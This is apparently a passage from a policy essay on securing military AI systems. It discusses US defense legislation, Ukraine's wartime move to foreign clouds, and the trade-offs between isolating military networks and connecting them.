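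The Pentagon also had to send two congressional committees a review of its AI security by 31 August 2026. The review had to cover AI software that staff use without permission, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the review, so outsiders may not be able to judge how well it has complied.

United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The framework must cover the model's files, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate it. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section sets a 180-day deadline for a progress update but none for the framework.

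The section also directs the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. This is sensible in principle, since a rule that keeps a useful defensive tool from soldiers could do more harm than good. But delay is easier to measure than prevented intrusions, so the comparison may favour speed.

These rules mostly concern the AI system and its suppliers. Neither section mentions false reports from outside sensors or public feeds, which can mislead a model even when nobody has tampered with it.

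### The case for connection

Ukraine's experience is the strongest evidence that connection can protect a state at war. Ukrainian law required some government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the law about a week before the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ministries then began copying their data to foreign commercial clouds. Amazon sent portable storage devices through Poland and said by that summer that it had helped move more than 10 million gigabytes. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre and that Russian hackers attacked other local servers with data-destroying programs. It said services in the cloud kept running.

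Both companies sell cloud services, but the basic logic is sound, because a missile that destroys a building in Kyiv cannot destroy a copy of its data in another country. Ukraine later allowed its armed forces to host Delta, their battlefield mapping system, abroad as well. Hosting the system abroad does not protect it from every attack. In December 2022, Ukrainian officials warned that hackers were sending Delta users malware disguised as a security certificate.

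The foreign data centres were also in countries that Russia has been reluctant to attack. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had no such protection from Iranian drones in 2026. Moving data to a cloud therefore helps most when it is stored beyond the enemy's reach, or at least in several distant places.

Krokowski (2025), in *Stove-Piped Systems Will Strangle Advanced AI in the Cradle*, argues instead that armed forces should use open platforms and standards, so that AI agents can draw on every system at a base. In an imagined war between the United States and China, swarms of drones attack an island base. One of the defenders' AI models recognises the swarm in sensor data and another predicts its tactics, but the two cannot share results because they belong to closed systems. Operators have to combine the results by hand and may run out of time.

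The scenario is invented, and Krokowski is a director at Booz Allen who works on software of this kind. The argument about time is still persuasive, since people cannot copy results between screens fast enough to stop a swarm. But systems that share an open message standard can still restrict access, using a gateway that checks each message and rejects any that the sender is not authorized to send. Krokowski's essay does not discuss what an intruder could do with the connections it recommends.

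These arguments conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern different links.

| Link | Isolation | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Keeps out an intruder who controls the provider's public cloud | Keeps copies out of reach of bombs, as in Ukraine |
| Shared models and software | Does little about flaws that arrive with the files | Brings fixes sooner, and sometimes faulty updates |
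| Civilian data and communications | Impractical if the system needs outside data | Lets independent sources expose a false report |
| Links between military systems | Slows the spread, but people may carry files across, as with Agent.btz | Saves time in combat, as Krokowski argues |

Stuxnet and Agent.btz show that isolated networks can still be compromised. That is a reason to monitor them, but not to connect them to the internet. Ukraine's experience shows the value of keeping copies of data in distant places. An armed force could also keep such copies in its own isolated data centres, if it had enough of them in safe locations. Krokowski's argument applies to systems that must react together within seconds or minutes, so it does not justify running a targeting model on the same cloud platform as payroll.

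The hardest systems to protect are those that need both secrecy and fresh outside data, such as ones that track ships. A navy can run its tracking model on an isolated network and bring in position reports through a one-way gateway. That would protect the model's files and the navy's plans, but reports with false positions or ship names would still get through.
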